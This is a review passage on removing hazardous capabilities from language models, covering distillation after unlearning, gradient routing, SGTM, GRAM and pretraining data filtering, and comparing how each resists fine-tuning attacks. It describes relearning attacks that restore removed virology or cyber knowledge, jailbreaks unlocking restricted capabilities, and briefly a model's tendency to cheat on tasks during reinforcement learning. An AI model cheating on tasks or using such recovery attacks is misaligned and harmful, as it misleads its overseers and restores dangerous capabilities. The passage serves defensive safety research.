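The lead author's later essay, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, concludes from this work that a model has to be substantially damaged before a capability can be permanently removed, and that efficient removal from a finished model may be impossible. It adds that the developer still has to restore the wanted behaviour after the damage and check that the capability doesn't return under attack.

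*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports contrary evidence from 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. The attack did not undo forgetting that occurred while the retain loss stayed within 0.1% of its starting value, but it usually reversed forgetting that occurred after that point.

In the essay, damage means changes to the structure in the weights, while in the CIR paper it means harm to general performance. A precise edit could in principle change much of that structure and do little harm to general performance. The CIR result is therefore a real challenge to the claim that lasting removal must take nearly as much work as retraining, but it isn't a refutation, because CIR's resistance is incomplete. In Xiao and colleagues' later tests, a model edited with CIR regained 17 points on cyber questions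 after retraining.

### Capabilities that leak through the teacher

A teacher can fail every direct question about a subject and still pass on information about it through its other predictions. The researchers give the example of a company with data centres in two cities, one of them secret. A developer removes every sentence about the secret site from the distillation text but keeps a harmless sentence about the public one. After the words "the data centre is in", the teacher gives both cities a high probability, so the student learns both, whereas a model trained on the text alone would learn only the public one.

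In an early experiment with TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, researchers made a small teacher model unlearn how to write stories involving trees, then distilled it into a small student. The student relearned the skill easily, which the researchers say wouldn't have happened with filtered training data. Stories with and without trees are otherwise very similar, so the teacher's predictions on one kind carry information about the other. English and Korean have far less in common, but hazardous virology is closer to the TinyStories case because it shares most of its vocabulary and methods with ordinary virology.

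Work on distillation for other purposes confirms that students can learn about subjects missing from their training text. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) calls this unseen knowledge transfer and describes the knowledge as fragile, because students often lose it when they later learn from another teacher. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that distillation reduced memorisation of training data by more than half compared with standard fine-tuning. "Hard" distillation, which doesn't use the teacher's full probabilities, passed on 2.7 times as many teacher-specific examples as the "soft" kind that Lee and colleagues use. Using the full probabilities may therefore pass on fewer verbatim memories, but memorised passages are only a small part of a capability.

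Subliminal learning would matter more for UNDO than for a fresh student. In subliminal learning, a teacher passes a trait, such as an obsession with cats, to a student through lists of numbers. The later essay notes that this works only when the two models share their starting weights, and cites this as support for distilling into random weights. UNDO's student is a damaged copy of its teacher, so it lacks that protection. However, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect disappears when training changes the whole model instead of small add-on matrices. UNDO changes the whole model, so the risk is probably small, but the finding also weakens the essay's explanation of why fresh weights help.

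### Is it filtering by another name?

The same commenter on the LessWrong post questioned whether unlearning adds anything beyond filtering. In the commenter's view, an RMU model produces noise when it detects hazardous text and otherwise behaves almost exactly like the original. Distilling it would then amount to using it as a classifier for choosing which text to skip, and the developer could instead train an ordinary classifier on the same few labels. The RMU model would also leak whatever the original model leaks on harmless text.

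The researchers replied that small changes in the teacher's predictions on harmless text are probably important, but they hadn't tested this. RMU's weak result on arithmetic fits the objection, though the teacher's poor scores explain it equally well. A direct test would be to distil the original model on text filtered by a classifier, distil the unlearned model on all the text, and compare how fast the two students relearn.

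Their other answer is that distillation lets a developer observe a capability in a finished model and adjust the unlearning until the behaviour is gone, before running the compute-intensive step. A developer who filters has to predict which documents will produce the capability and learns the effect of filtering only after training a model. A low-compute UNDO run could serve as a trial, which the commenter agreed made the method more relevant.

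Distilling an unlearned model adds the least cost for companies that already planned to distil. They usually distil before post-training, so they would have to apply unlearning to the pretrained model, before it learns to refuse requests. Proud and Fram, whose own tests of unlearning on finished models all failed, plan to try a related method, in which they reset parts of a model's activations and then distil harmless behaviour back from a teacher trained on filtered data.

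## Routing gradients into removable parts during pretraining

Editing a finished model often requires searching for the weights that hold a capability, and the searches described earlier often did little better than picking weights at random. A developer training a model from scratch can avoid this search by deciding in advance where the capability will be stored. In gradient routing, the developer sets aside a small part of the network, lets labelled examples of the unwanted subject update only that part, and deletes that part when training ends.

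Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. In simplified form, it adds one factor to the ordinary training step for each weight $\theta_j$:

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

The mask $m_j(x)$ depends on the label of the example $x$. When the mask is 1, the weight learns from the example as usual, and when it is 0, the weight stays the same. The loss $L$ is ordinary cross-entropy, so the model learns to predict hazardous text as well as it can, and the developer doesn't have to balance a forget loss against a retain loss. But routing has to happen while the model is learning the capability, so it can't help with a model that already has it.

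### One batch, step by step

Cloud and colleagues tested the method on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The aim was to remove the ability to write stories involving trees. Stories with words such as "tree" or "forest" made up the forget set, a fifth of the data. Training worked as follows:

1. Before training, the researchers added extra neurons to some of the layers. Neurons are the units inside the blocks that process each token separately.
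2. When a batch contained a labelled tree story, all the neurons, original and extra, took part in predicting its text.
3. On selected tokens of that story, the extra neurons learned at the full rate. The original neurons in the same layers learned at a reduced rate, which could be zero or even negative. A negative rate amounts to gradient ascent.
4. Other stories updated the whole network as usual.
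5. After training, the researchers deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the rest of the model on stories without trees, to repair the damage from the deletion.

### Absorption

The main argument for routing is that some relevant examples will go unlabelled, and the removable part tends to learn from those too. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. If the labels were perfect, a developer could leave the labelled text out of the training data instead.

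A model with two weights shows how routing could work. Suppose the model's skill at a subject is $r + f$, where $r$ is in the main network and $f$ is in the removable part. Both start at 0, and training moves their sum towards 1. A labelled example updates only $f$, and an unlabelled one updates both equally. If the two kinds alternate in small steps, $f$ grows twice as fast as $r$, and training ends with $f = 2/3$ and $r = 1/3$. Deleting $f$ leaves a third of the skill. Filtering out the labelled half instead would leave the main network with the full skill, because the unlabelled examples would still train it to 1.

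Cloud and colleagues give a similar explanation for real networks. The labelled examples create features in the removable part that are useful for the whole subject. The model also uses those features on unlabelled text, which lowers its errors on that text, so the rest of the network doesn't learn the same features. This requires the removable part to be active on unlabelled text. DEMix, an older design, has several separate modules in each layer, and only one of them processes a given text. Deleting its tree module removed nothing unless every tree story had a label.

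Absorption can also extend to related subjects. In a 303-million-parameter model, the researchers routed only the token "California" to a single number in the activations. The tokens most closely aligned with that number after training included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

When some tree stories lacked labels, gradient routing removed more of the capability than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 tree stories. But it also raised the loss on other stories, and the increase grew with the amount of routed text. When every story was labelled, filtering resisted retraining best, and gradient routing did no better than RMU after a correction for the general damage from routing.

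Deleting part of a network can greatly harm its general performance. In a 700-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed the gradients for 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on WMDP's biology papers and by 1.94 on general web text. After 32 steps of repair training on web text and a short retraining on two of the biology papers, the removal was selective but modest, with the loss still 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on web text. They also found the method sensitive to the choice of text to route, the part of the network to route it to and the strength of the mask.

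### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version with less collateral damage, called selective gradient masking or SGTM. The 2024 method blocked gradients as they passed backwards through certain neurons, which also changed the gradients reaching earlier layers. It also let some weights outside the removable part learn from the forget set. SGTM computes every gradient normally, then sets those of the main network to zero before the update. It does this in all layers and sorts the text into three groups:

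| Text | Weights used for prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget | All | Removable part |
| Labelled as retain | Main network | Main network |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The retain examples train the main network to work without the removable part, which will later be deleted. In each layer of the models described below, the removable part is only 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens.

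Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to remove. When they withheld the labels from some of the Spanish stories, filtering quickly became less effective than SGTM, because the model learned a good deal of Spanish from even a few unfiltered stories. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model's final loss on Spanish nearly matched that of a model trained with a perfect filter. Its English was slightly worse, about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

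The researchers measured how much Spanish leaked into the main network by calculating how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much from them as an ordinary model learns from 965,000. That is a leakage of 0.7%, compared with 100% by definition for a filter. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, though all of these models are tiny.

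Measurements inside one of the models partly support the absorption account. With all masks switched off, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the removable part than English text. But the two languages produced gradients of similar size in the main network, so size alone can't explain why so little Spanish leaked into it. Shilov and colleagues suspect the direction of the gradients also matters.

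The other main experiment aimed to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own topic classifier supplied the labels, so they include any errors it made. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

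The three middle columns of the table below give the compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. The last column gives the number of fine-tuning steps that brought the biology loss back to the ordinary model's level.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring sciences | General subjects | Steps to recover biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
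| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |
| RMU | | | | 50 |

The SGTM model took seven times as many steps to recover as the RMU model, but barely more than the filtered models. Its slightly weaker general performance may explain some of this resistance to recovery. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early to match SGTM's general loss, the SGTM model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one. SGTM's biology loss also fell faster at first, so the method seems to have removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

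The filters have negative penalties on general subjects because they replaced the dropped articles with more general text. SGTM removed the most biology, and it had higher biology loss at any given loss on other subjects. But by the end of training it had also removed much more medical and chemistry knowledge than the weak filter. A developer who needs a model that is good at medicine might reasonably choose the weak filter.

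SGTM could also produce two models from one training run, a full version for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else. However, the better the method confines a subject to a small part of the network, the less well the full model learns it. With the settings behind the table, the full version was weak in biology, with a compute penalty of 85% before any deletion. Looser masking cut that penalty to 30%, but it also lowered the penalty after deletion to 88%, which means the deletion was less effective.

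### Gradient-routed auxiliary modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed their method, GRAM, to produce several sets of capabilities from one model. Each layer has a large core block, $E_1$, and a small auxiliary module for each restricted subject. The layer adds up the outputs of the core and of any modules that are switched on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i>1} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

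Here $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module are both used to make the prediction. The module learns from every such batch, but the core learns from only some of them (half in the main experiment). Raising this share makes the full model better at virology and the removal less complete. The core learns from every batch of general text, and in a fifth of these batches a randomly chosen module is also on, so that the core learns to work with or without the modules. After training, the developer can remove any subject by deleting its module.

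**The compute ratio.** Roland and colleagues measure performance against a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data. Let $s(\ell)$ be the training step at which the baseline's loss on a subject reached $\ell$. The compute ratio of another model is

$$\text{CR} = \frac{s(\ell_{\text{model}})}{s(\ell_{\text{baseline}})},$$

where both losses come from the end of training. Suppose the baseline trained for 10,000 steps and its virology loss was 2.7 at step 6,000 and 2.5 at the end. If a GRAM model has a virology loss of 2.7 with its virology module off, its compute ratio is 0.6. Ideally, the ratio is at least 1 for subjects to keep and 0 for subjects to remove.

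General text teaches a model grammar and ordinary vocabulary, which also help it predict virology papers, so even a model that has never seen such a paper has a ratio well above zero. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the knowledge remains. In a test on children's stories, the ratio for one topic was 0.65 for a model trained without that topic and 0.61 for GRAM with the topic's module off.

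The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The four restricted subjects, with about 40 million tokens each, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Roland and colleagues compared one GRAM model with five filtered models, one trained without any of the four subjects and four trained with one subject each.

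GRAM performed close to the filtered models on general text, the subjects to keep and the subjects to remove, using a fifth of the training compute. It also resisted fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of the removed subjects roughly as well as the filtered models did. The same fine-tuning mostly reversed unlearning with MaxEnt.

A simpler method did equally well in this test. The researchers trained a model on general text only, then taught it each restricted subject through a separate set of small add-on matrices. GRAM did better when they combined subjects. With all four modules on, its virology performance matched that of the virology module alone. Switching on all four sets of matrices made the other model worse at everything. Four modules allow 16 combinations, each of which would otherwise need its own filtered model.

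**Missing labels.** GRAM most clearly outperformed filtering when half the training data had no labels. The researchers trained GRAM on the unlabelled half with every module active, and treated that half as general text for the other methods. The average ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and the add-on matrices. A ratio of 0.85 means that the filtered models predicted the restricted text as well as the baseline had 85% of the way through its training, so filtering had removed very little.

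This test was probably easier for GRAM than real data would be. A real classifier's mistakes aren't random. It tends to miss unusual or disguised documents, which may differ too much from the labelled ones for the module to absorb. Roland and colleagues list such errors as a subject for future research.

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data in step with model size. GRAM's results were close to filtering's at every size. General performance stayed near the baseline's, while the ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. The researchers speculate that small models mostly learn general language, which helps with any subject, while larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge that general text can't replace.

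The ratio is a relative measure, and the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. They also recovered less after fine-tuning, but partly because the attack stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and at 5 billion parameters GRAM's score on virology, the subject it was meant to keep, was unexpectedly high.

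**Limits.** Roland and colleagues don't know how later training, such as instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, would affect the separation. This matters because every commercial assistant goes through such training, which could strengthen the separation or erode it. They also note that the method would make a production system considerably more complex, that cross-entropy may miss some of what users care about, and that it may be impossible for any method to separate a dangerous capability from a useful one that overlaps with it.

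Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) later applied routing to post-training in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, using models with up to 32 billion parameters. They aimed to remove a tendency to cheat on tasks rather than knowledge of a subject. Alex Cloud co-wrote all four of these gradient routing papers, so replications by independent groups would add a lot to the evidence.

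### Filtering as the yardstick

Routing has to do at least as well as filtering the training data, which works well when the labels are good. *Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filters for biology related to weapons. It flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of key terms, which came to 8.4% of the main corpus. The strong filter removed all flagged documents. The weak filter did the same in the main corpus, but in the last stage of training it kept the flagged documents that a classifier judged harmless, which reduced the share removed in that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

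The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers, over ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but had no effect on the filtered models. The researchers found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so they used two stricter versions of the test. One left out questions whose answers other models could guess from the options alone, and the other scored each answer without showing the model the other options. Many of the WMDP scores that other groups report come from the full set of questions.

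However, the filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and such a passage together. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness.

Filtering can also work on single tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters by hiding medical tokens from the model or skipping them when computing the loss. A model trained without filtering could match the largest token-filtered model's loss on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were dropped. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

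Other results are weaker. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to chance, with no significant loss on other tests. Choosing a classifier was part of the difficulty, because the one that did best on artificial test documents did not help when the researchers added it to the filter for real pretraining text.

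Filtering is the better choice for a developer who has complete and accurate labels and wants one restricted model. It is simpler, resists relearning at least as well as routing, and avoids SGTM's penalty on general subjects. Routing does better when many relevant documents have no label, or when the developer wants several versions of a model from one training run.

The case for routing with poor labels is slightly weaker than it looks from the 0.60 and 0.85, because the filter in that comparison kept every unlabelled document. A developer can also set a weak classifier to remove anything slightly suspicious. Rathi and Radford found that this still works well with enough pretraining compute, though it removes more harmless text. In Shilov and colleagues' tests with simulated classifiers, SGTM removed more of the model's Spanish ability than filtering did whenever the classifier missed any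 Spanish text, but it usually left the model worse at English.

### What developers have used

Filtering is the only one of the three approaches that developers' own documents confirm was used in released models, and those documents give few details. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the model card of OpenAI's August 2025 open-weight model, which says OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* is vaguer, describing the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety".

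Rathi and Radford write that most leading labs do some basic filtering. But *Deep Ignorance* reports that none of the developers that mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, one of its authors, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. Chen, Tucker and colleagues describe their work as an experiment and don't link it to any released Claude model.

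Gradient routing is still at the research stage. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, who worked on GRAM at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, write in a summary that it "has not been applied to production models at Anthropic". These documents also give no evidence of unlearning in a released model. The closest case is Claude Opus 4.7, since Anthropic says it experimented with reducing that model's cyber capabilities during training.

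Companies already give different users different capabilities by placing safeguards around a single model. Anthropic did this again in September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the successors to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that a group of testers would get Astra's advanced cybersecurity capabilities first, with wider access for defensive work to follow. The model that serves the public may therefore still have the restricted capability, and a successful jailbreak could unlock it.

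With GRAM, a company could switch off a module for ordinary users, or delete it before publishing the weights. For models that a company hosts itself, *Deep Ignorance* suggests filtering the training data and giving trusted users a database of the missing material, which the model can read in its prompt. This needs no new architecture, but it depends on the model understanding documents about a subject left out of its training.

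Either option would probably work better for virology than for cybersecurity. As the example of Claude Opus 5 suggested, much of a model's cyber skill comes from general programming ability, and removing a module that contained this ability would make the model worse at programming.
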